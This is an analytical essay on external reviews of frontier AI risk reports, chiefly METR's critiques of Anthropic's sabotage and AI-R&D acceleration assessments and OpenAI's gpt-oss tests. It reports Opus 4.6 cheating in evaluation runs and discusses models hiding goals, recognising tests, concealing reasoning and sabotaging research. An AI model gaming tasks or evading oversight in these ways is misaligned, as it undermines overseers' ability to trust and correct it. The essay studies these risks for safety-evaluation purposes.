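Requiring approval before release would also miss some dangers. The two incidents that the EU is investigating happened during testing, so such a rule would not have prevented either. It might even lead companies to keep their riskiest models for internal use, where outsiders see less. A regulator worried about agents escaping would need powers over how developers train and test models.

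A law could instead shift the burden of proof over time. The regulator might need only a serious, documented concern to pause a model for 45 days, with a quick court hearing if the developer objected. The developer would have to answer that concern to lift the pause early, and the regulator would have to produce stronger evidence to extend it. The regulator would need access to the model to look for that evidence. This would limit the damage from a bad decision by either side, but a 45-day pause would do little about weights the developer had already published.

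## METR's first reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In August 2025, before most of these laws took effect, Anthropic gave METR a draft of its first risk report and asked for a public critique. METR published that critique in October 2025 and reviewed two more of Anthropic's safety cases in March and May 2026. Each time, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but objected to parts of the argument. It listed and graded each objection, so readers can follow which ones Anthropic answered.

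### How METR grades a safety case

METR picks out the major claims in a report and judges each in three ways, set out in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

| What METR judges | The question it asks |
|---|---|
| Adequacy of information | Is the evidence clear, or could the developer easily settle a doubt by sharing more? |
| Analytical rigour | Does the reasoning support the claim, and is the report as confident as it should be? |
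| Agreement | Does METR think the claim has strong support, from the report or from anywhere else? |

METR then grades each objection by its effect on the report's main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but doesn't overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably make METR reject the conclusion. METR marks a claim "sufficient" if it finds only minor issues with it, or none.

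For example, Anthropic mentioned in its first report that the model was easy to trick into ignoring its rules, and took this as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR thought that being easy to trick had almost nothing to do with being bad at complex tasks, but it graded the issue minor because the conclusion did not depend on that evidence.

"Adequacy of information" covers whether Anthropic clearly presented the evidence it had, not whether that evidence was sufficient. In one version of its May review, METR called the evidence in a case inadequate but found no fault with the information.

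The severity grades also depend on how safe the reviewer already thinks the model is. If METR is confident in the model's safety for reasons other than Anthropic's argument, hardly any flaw in that argument can change the conclusion and so count as critical. METR graded no issue critical in any of the three reviews. In May, though, METR wrote that without evidence from outside the report, it would have asked for much more information and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not reassured it. A reader could easily mistake "no critical issues" for a finding that the argument was nearly good enough.

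### The pilot review of October 2025

Anthropic's first risk report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It argued that the risk of "sabotage", meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, was very low but not negligible. The report described nine ways this might happen, such as a model undermining safety research or leaking the company's secrets. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

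METR saw the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and sample data from earlier tests. It also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions that its assessment would depend on and asked the company to confirm each one. Some were about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Researchers read this text for signs of bad intentions, so they need to know whether training has encouraged the model to make it look innocent.

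Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is probably the best example in these reviews of a developer correcting its beliefs about its own model because an outsider asked a question. A reader with only the finished report could not have asked Anthropic for those details.

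Other checks were more limited. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, in case those answers were wrong. Anthropic let METR contact staff privately, but METR interviewed only one person before publishing, and that person's account did not substantially conflict with Anthropic's. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessors, although it considered this information especially important for judging what the model could do.

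METR agreed that the model was unreliable at complex tasks and that each of the nine dangers added little risk. It "mostly agreed" with the other two general claims. Its main worry was that a model might have bad aims that never showed up in its written reasoning, and that Anthropic's tests might miss them. This possibility slightly lowered METR's confidence in the conclusion, but METR thought it unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and people's experience with earlier models.

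METR calls the risk "low" in its summary but "very low" in the body of the review, which is what Anthropic had claimed. METR may not have intended a difference. But because the criterion is qualitative, readers have only these words to judge by and cannot tell whether the two organisations agreed exactly or only roughly.

An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. Anthropic had addressed many of the earlier issues that were removed, either by revising its report or by answering METR directly. A footnote gives the earlier counts, but METR published only the final review, so outsiders could not learn what most of the removed issues were.

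One minor objection that METR still had was that Anthropic had not identified which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. The EU's Code of Practice similarly requires developers to describe the conditions under which their justification would fail.

### Two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic sent METR a new sabotage report, this time on Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked more than two dozen questions and shared a draft review on 25 February. Six days later, Anthropic sent back a revised report. METR then published two reviews, both titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, one covering the original report and the other the revised version, so readers could see what the exchange had changed. Similarly, British nuclear inspectors rate a safety case as the operator first submitted it, even if the operator later fixes it.

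The table gives METR's grade for analytical rigour, followed by its level of agreement.

| Anthropic's claim | As first received | As revised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usual training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Significant issues; mostly agree | Sufficient; agree |
| Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient; agree | No change |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues; uncertain | No change |
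| The model's limits and Anthropic's safeguards make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues; agree | No change |
| The overall risk is very low but not negligible | Significant issues; agree | No change |

The revision removed 2 of the 8 significant issues and 6 of the 15 minor ones. Anthropic could address most of these by writing a clearer or more careful argument. For instance, METR had complained that some statements came with no reasoning, and that Anthropic had not explained what abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. It had also objected that Anthropic traced dangerous goals almost entirely to one stage of training, when they might arise in others.

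Resolving most of the significant objections that remained would have required new research. METR expected that the model could recognise Anthropic's test scenarios as artificial, which would make its good behaviour in them less informative. To answer this, Anthropic would have had to study how often the model recognises a test and how much that changes its behaviour, which it could hardly have done in six days. METR also wanted stronger tests of how well the model could reason without revealing its reasoning. Like the doubts of the sceptic in the earlier example, who questioned whether a test would expose a dangerous ability, these objections cannot be settled by explaining the existing results better.

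One of the remaining significant issues was that the Opus 4.6 report left out an assumption stated in the 2025 report, that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale. METR thought the argument about sabotage inside other companies was much weaker without it. If the assumption was still true, Anthropic could have restored it by adding a sentence, without doing any research.

METR agreed that the overall risk was very low even though it was uncertain whether the model could hide dangerous goals. The report's claims partly back each other up, since hidden goals matter less if the model cannot carry out a complicated plan. METR also relied on evidence from outside the report. The public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and METR wrote that it would have been less confident otherwise.

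But some of METR's outside evidence raised doubts about Anthropic's assessment. In its own tests of how long a task the models could complete, METR found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in 5, though it had not tested the two models in quite the same way. METR thought Anthropic's assessment might have missed other misbehaviour, some of it possibly worse, but did not think the cheating proved that the model had dangerous goals.

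METR also pointed out that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals. METR graded this issue minor, and it remained after the revision. It seems more important than that, because a developer can describe almost any bad result as compatible with "very low" risk if nobody decides beforehand what would count against the claim.

### Objections settled in private

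METR withdrew some objections because of information that Anthropic never put in its report, and marked them "resolved by private correspondence". The first of the two March reviews had three of these, all originally minor. In one, METR had said that Anthropic needed to explain why Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research. Anthropic told METR the cause, and METR withdrew the objection without publishing the explanation.

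METR downgraded another issue from significant to minor. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power, and METR thought Anthropic had not reported enough about the scan. Anthropic privately gave METR more results and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic staff had then done a basic check of those tasks by hand, and the tasks seemed no more worrying than the rest.

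Readers can at least tell from the label that METR knows something they don't. But a reader who found the original objection convincing has to trust METR that the answer was good. If that reader still disagrees with METR, the reason may be that METR has seen evidence the reader hasn't, which Anthropic could fix by publishing its answer. Anthropic did so in one case. METR had wanted to know how badly the model did on a test that Anthropic had dismissed as unreliable, and Anthropic confirmed that the score was low. METR removed the entry after Anthropic added information to the revised report.

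Anthropic privately told METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems and that the model would probably have scored lower without them. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability the experiment measured, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

### The survey of 16 employees

METR's May 2026 review covered a different document, Anthropic's February *Risk Report*, specifically its section on whether AI could automate research and development. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating such work, and that this was enough to make the risk very low.

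Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. According to Anthropic, the model had reached or nearly reached the top of the scale on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 cutoff Anthropic had set for ruling out that equivalence. Anthropic's argument therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical employees.

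The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through a long task). Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. The answers had changed along the way:

| | Unlikely (under 50%) | Likely | Already possible | No direct answer |
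|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After Anthropic's follow-up | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic sent direct messages to the five people whose answers implied more risk. It explained that they either had "an easier or different threshold" in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR wrote in its March reviews that all five had changed their answers, but later learned from Anthropic that one of them never directly answered the question. Anthropic replied that this person "was clearly answering something different".

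Anthropic may well have been right that the participant misunderstood the question. But if so, the participant had not answered it, and Anthropic had counted the person as a "no". METR graded this a significant issue and suggested saying instead that one participant did not directly answer and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

METR also worried that people might feel pressure to give the company a reassuring answer in conversation. It saw no sign of strong pressure here, though it had only summaries of the exchanges, and it graded the issue minor. The follow-up could have biased the result even without pressure. If some of the five worried employees had misread the question, some of the eleven others might have too. Anthropic followed up only with the five, so any corrections would tend to reduce the number of worried employees.

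The answer options were a worse problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have picked the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. If all 16 had put it at 45%, Anthropic would still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

A 45% chance that a model could replace a junior researcher implies a lower chance of catastrophe, because other things would also have to go wrong. But Anthropic chose to argue only from the model's lack of ability, without separately discussing how people used it or how it behaved. Its claim that the risk was "very low" therefore rested almost entirely on the survey, which could not distinguish a very low chance from one slightly below 50%.

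METR recommended adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting people write any percentage. This would not have required false precision, because an employee can probably tell whether the right figure is closer to 2% or 45%, even if nobody can say whether it is 2% or 3%.

METR raised three other significant issues:

- **Whether staff can judge.** METR has run randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, and they left it sceptical that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical that employees could judge what better tools would get out of a model they had not used much.
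- **Partial automation.** AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people choose the direction. Anthropic had ruled out only full automation.
- **Other fields.** Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for dangerous research in general, such as work on biological weapons. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an argument for it.

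METR graded the small sample and the survey's wording as minor issues. Employees read in the survey's title and opening lines that their answers would help decide whether Anthropic had to treat the model as more dangerous. The key question appeared in a table of abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk was very low, but it was "uncertain" whether this inability was enough to make the risk low. Anthropic privately sent METR more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how Anthropic staff used the model. METR found this evidence useful, but not enough on its own to show that the risk was very low.

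### What the revisions changed

In May, METR again wrote two reviews, but this time it had no revised report to work from. It expected Anthropic to say that one employee never directly answered, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools to match the survey question. METR's updated review therefore removed one significant issue and one minor issue.

After these changes, METR had no remaining complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but the evidence was the same. The revised report would describe the survey more accurately, but the survey still had 16 participants and a lowest option of "under 50%". METR recommended that readers use its original review because it covered the report as Anthropic had submitted it. METR promised another update if changes to the public report materially affected its opinions, as METR (2026) had also done in March.

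| Review | Issues before revision | Issues after revision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor |
| March 2026 | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor |
| May 2026 | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |

These counts are only a rough guide, since METR decides whether to list a complaint as one issue or two. But in both 2026 reviews, METR agreed with the main conclusion to the same extent before and after the revision. The exchange helped correct mistakes and clarify arguments, but did much less to resolve METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's tests and survey could have detected a problem. Several of those doubts recurred. For example, METR warned in October 2025 that a model might recognise Anthropic's tests, and it raised the same objection to the next model's report in March.

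### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

METR did a different kind of review for OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI was preparing to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which would let anyone train the model further. Before the release, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could through extra training in biology and cybersecurity, to see whether it would reach "High" capability, a threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. It first tried the method on another of its models, o4-mini, and asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method and the preliminary results. It then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b in light of their recommendations.

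OpenAI did not ask them to run such experiments themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure for it. OpenAI would also consider only recommendations that related to catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR (2025) did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea, so its review contains no verdict on the model's safety.

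METR made 17 recommendations and classed 6 of them as highly urgent. By its own count, OpenAI implemented 8:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out more of the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Running additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Reducing the risk | 1 | 0 |
| Providing other information | 3 | 1 |

Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert score on the other three biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so a small error in this test might have decided whether a model counted as "High". After METR asked for more checks, OpenAI added training data on faulty procedures and a similar test built from unpublished procedures.

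OpenAI's reviewers made 22 recommendations in total. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked highly urgent, and published its reasons for declining the other three urgent ones. One of these was to stop using ProtocolQA in deciding whether a model is "High", because the test covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI replied that ProtocolQA had limitations but measured something that OpenAI's other tests did not. Another was to let the model make several attempts in every test and keep the best one. OpenAI declined because it had already done this in some tests and expected little more from doing it in all of them.

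These published reasons let a reader judge whether OpenAI was right to refuse. OpenAI was less open about METR's most important request, which was to explain what makes a model "High". OpenAI listed this recommendation as implemented, but METR counted it as only partially addressed, which probably explains why OpenAI reported adopting 9 of METR's 17 recommendations and METR counted 8. OpenAI had told METR that it decides whether a model is "High" through "a holistic process" that includes test results, safeguards and other factors. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

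An outsider could therefore accept all of OpenAI's test results and still be unable to check its conclusion that the model fell short of "High". OpenAI could have fixed this without new research by showing its reviewers the thresholds before running the tests. METR suggested a similar compromise, in which a developer may update its thresholds regularly but must share them before any evaluation that uses them.

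The OpenAI review had one big advantage over the Anthropic reviews because METR's recommendations arrived while OpenAI could still improve its tests and reconsider the release. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports after people were already using the models, so its best objections could mostly help only with the next report.

But outsiders can learn less about what METR's work for OpenAI achieved. METR's post originally compared an early draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version to show how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear thresholds. METR removed the comparison at OpenAI's request, because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. Anthropic let METR publish this kind of comparison in 2026.

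## The dispute over Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published another risk report and judged the risk from automated research to be low. METR agreed about the risk but thought Anthropic might already have crossed one of its own capability thresholds. By then, METR's staff had spent eleven weeks working at the company, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence they had found most informative.

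### What Anthropic concluded

The threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. The worry is that models will help build their successors too quickly for anyone to assess one generation before the next arrives. Anthropic's models could cross the threshold by becoming able to replace the company's researchers or through a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The dispute was about the acceleration, for which Anthropic used a doubling of the pace as its benchmark.

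In February, Anthropic ruled out only full automation, and METR objected that this ignored a large speed-up. In August, Anthropic addressed speed directly. This made its argument more relevant to the danger but harder to compare with February's, because a company could double its pace without being able to replace all its researchers.

In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its model Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products and internal systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research could no longer show further improvement because models were already scoring near the top, as ai.rud.is notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk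 Report* (2026).

Readers can't easily tell whether Anthropic had become more worried about automated research. According to ai.rud.is, the risk "stays at" low, though "with noticeably less conviction". But METR's May review reported Anthropic's February conclusion as "very low", which would make August's "low" an increase. METR is probably right, because it had reviewed that section closely. Readers wouldn't have to guess what dropping "very" meant if Anthropic had given even a rough probability range for each term.

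### What METR found

In its review, published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These two judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than her colleagues after reading their assessment. She wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have "already been crossed", as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) But METR's review was about July and Cotra was writing in November, so both could be right if Anthropic's research kept speeding up over the summer.

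METR had also read a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic sounded much less certain. Brinsa writes that the company's central estimate was just below two and that it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", which is very close to what METR concluded three months later. Much of the apparent disagreement was therefore between METR and the public version, in which Anthropic answered "not yet" without qualification.

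According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because "less than two" is literally true of 1.97 but implies that the estimate is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from two.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

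### How METR estimated the acceleration

Alongside the review, METR published its own assessment of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

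Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, though the company could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

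The most important public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Its main estimate was that they rose 1.9 times as fast after that date.

The answer depends heavily on the earlier period. If progress was unusually slow when it averaged 10 points a year, and Anthropic's normal rate was 13, the same recent progress would be an acceleration by a factor of only about 1.5. These numbers are invented, but METR did consider that a slow stretch before late 2025 might have exaggerated its result.

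METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this estimate. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the test tasks were, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The evidence therefore doesn't rule out a small acceleration, although the confidence interval alone would suggest that it does.

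When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4 may be misleading. Repeating the analysis would not show which explanation is right.

Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could explain the data as a single jump, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. Adding the internal models makes that explanation much less convincing. Newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. METR dated an unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, a date outsiders would have no way of knowing.

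Several other figures for Anthropic's speed were in circulation, and they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 12 times | How much faster staff thought the best internal model made their own work, on average, in informal polls in October |
| 8 times | The rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026 |
| 1.97 times | The acceleration implied by one indicator in Anthropic's private August report |
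| 1.9 times | The growth of Anthropic's index scores since October 2025, relative to their earlier growth |
| 1.4 times | METR's estimate when it included models from all developers |

The two largest figures are the weakest evidence of how quickly Anthropic can produce a better model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold rise in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. METR treated the polls, in which staff voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait days for a training run, and the experiment may turn out to be useless.

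News organisations left out some of the uncertainty when they reported the result. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year before. That fairly summarises METR's central estimate, but the estimate covers only clearly specified, gradable tasks, and METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to other work.

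### What the two sides disagreed about

Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "a factor of 2". It could mean that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before for any reason, or that AI alone had doubled the pace. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the overall rate had doubled from 1.0 to 2.0, AI would have added about 0.8 of the increase. The rate without AI would have been 1.2, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2). METR's central estimate would therefore put Anthropic at the threshold under the first meaning and below it under the second. Which meaning the threshold ought to have could not be settled by more data about Anthropic's research.

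"Plausible" is just as vague. If METR put the chance that Anthropic had crossed the threshold at 50% and Anthropic put it at 40%, METR might write "plausibly crossed" and Anthropic "not yet", even though they hardly disagreed. They could have found out how much they disagreed by each stating a probability that the factor was above two on 15 July.

The rest of the dispute was about measurement and inference. METR and Anthropic had most of the same data. METR writes that much of what it saw had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine them. The hardest question was how much of the acceleration AI had caused. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It thought that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

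In interviews, Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for its own view. To separate the causes, Anthropic could have randomly chosen teams work without AI for a few weeks. It would lose some research time, and the experiment would miss any benefit that takes months to appear, but both sides would have better evidence than recollections.

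Another question is whether faster research leads to greater danger. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, which probably makes it easier to believe that the risk was low in July. But researchers described "signs of life", early hints that such contributions might come soon, so the same argument may not work for much longer.

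The dispute was hard to settle partly because the threshold of 2 fell in the middle of everyone's range of uncertainty. METR's estimate, for example, ran from about 1.3 to 3. Two people with nearly identical beliefs can easily end up on opposite sides of such a threshold. Anthropic could avoid this problem by promising to act as soon as it can no longer confidently rule out that it has crossed a threshold. Its private statement that exceeding a factor of two "seems plausible" would then have been enough to require action, without any argument over the 1.97 figure. The drawback is that Anthropic would sometimes take unnecessary precautions.

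A developer may well need a rule like this soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. As measurements become less certain, warnings will tend to come later if the rule requires proof that the threshold has been crossed, and earlier if it only requires that a crossing can't be ruled out.

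### What outsiders could check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR says that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR had the right to say that Anthropic had used this power and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the missing items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some were hard even to describe without revealing confidential information.

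These are the things a sceptical reader would want to see. Someone who thinks AI research will soon hit a bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, would want METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it has a stronger argument than the one it was allowed to make public. He may be right, but a reader who finds the public argument weak has to take the stronger one on trust. METR itself says that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

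McCandlish conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify. Brinsa reports that he defended them because the missing information was commercially sensitive and might help competitors speed up. This is a serious argument, since helping every lab speed up would worsen the problem METR was studying. But a company could use the same argument to hide almost anything embarrassing about its research, and outsiders can't tell from a redacted page whether it has.

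Outsiders could check the evidence even if Anthropic doesn't publish it now. Anthropic could show the unredacted assessment to a second evaluator, who would report only whether METR's conclusions followed from it. It could also publish the redacted material after a year or so, when competitors would gain less from it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. The European Commission can already demand documents about a model.

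METR's other recent work for Anthropic had different terms. For example, METR drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was able to edit the draft before METR published it in September (METR, 2026).

| Publication in 2026 | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report* (May) | Internal models and non-public evidence from four companies | To approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed | No redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes them |
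| Summary on Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and ten business days of access for tests | To review and edit the text | METR signed off on the final text |
| Review of the misalignment section (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report only | To veto the review or redact any part | No redactions |
| Acceleration assessment (November) | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | To redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

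The October review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, covered a different part of the August report, the part on models with harmful aims. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. METR had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced its new terms for evaluators, so Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing it. Anthropic suggested minor changes to the wording and method, and METR made some of them without changing any conclusion.

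Anthropic removed nothing from METR's October review, when it had veto power, but removed a great deal later, when it could only redact. This is probably because METR had much less confidential information to reveal in October. An evaluator with more access can reach better conclusions, but may be able to show the public a smaller share of the reasons for them. Readers of the October review could at least know that METR had published everything it wanted to, although METR had seen only what Anthropic chose to write down.

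### How free METR is to disagree

According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's new terms, announced on 15 October, let METR publish its conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the acceleration assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic also gave METR's team equipment and a place to work.

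Financial independence doesn't solve the whole problem, because METR needs access to do this work and Anthropic can withdraw it. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

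The *Frontier Risk Report* involved similar compromises with four companies. METR wrote a private report for each of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company could then decide which non-public evidence about it METR could publish. METR says the companies had no editorial control, but choosing which evidence appears still gives a company some influence over how convincing a criticism looks.

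Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and too many personal connections to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

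Gyges was responding to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison seems too generous, because a bank can't remove its supervisors if it dislikes their findings, while Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR.

Curi reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that other critics have attacked evaluators for close ties to effective altruism. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about AI catastrophe. Someone who distrusts the movement might expect METR to exaggerate the risk, whereas Gyges expects METR to be too weak a check on Anthropic. METR could have both biases, each affecting different judgements, so criticism from both directions doesn't show that it is neutral.

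METR's record gives some evidence about its independence. It publicly called Anthropic's February evidence inadequate, said Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold that the company denied crossing, and told readers how much Anthropic had redacted. A captured reviewer would probably have avoided all three. But METR also agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in its first three reviews and again on automated research in November. The risk may really have been low each time, or METR may find it easier to criticise an argument than to reject a conclusion. We can't tell which from the reviews alone, because nobody knows what a completely independent reviewer with the same access would have concluded.

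Companies could find out more by letting several evaluators examine the same evidence. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks them to do this, and to encourage evaluators to share how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of company employees. More than a hundred researchers and others signed the letter in September, including one who works at METR.

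The signatories also ask for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that doesn't depend on favorable findings. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to be able to speak directly to a company's board. Direct access to the board would help with redactions, since the board could read evidence that the public can't. The signatories accept redactions that protect critical interests in intellectual property, security, privacy or public safety. Anthropic could argue that its redactions in November met that standard, and the letter doesn't specify who should decide.

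Better access and contracts won't be enough if nobody can repeat the evaluators' work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Anyone who has the index scores can fairly easily repeat METR's analysis of them. But METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration is a judgement based on a large amount of confidential evidence, and another evaluator might estimate 50% without either having made an obvious mistake.

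### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

An evaluator may be free to disagree and still have no effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looks at what companies did after outsiders found problems. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluations of advanced AI models, published by government institutes, academics and independent organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The evaluations contained 1,120 separate findings.

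A minority of the findings identified a serious danger in a particular company's model. The study classed 211 as adverse results that could indicate a safety hazard under companies' own safety frameworks, and 179 of these met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular fix, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly linked it to the finding.

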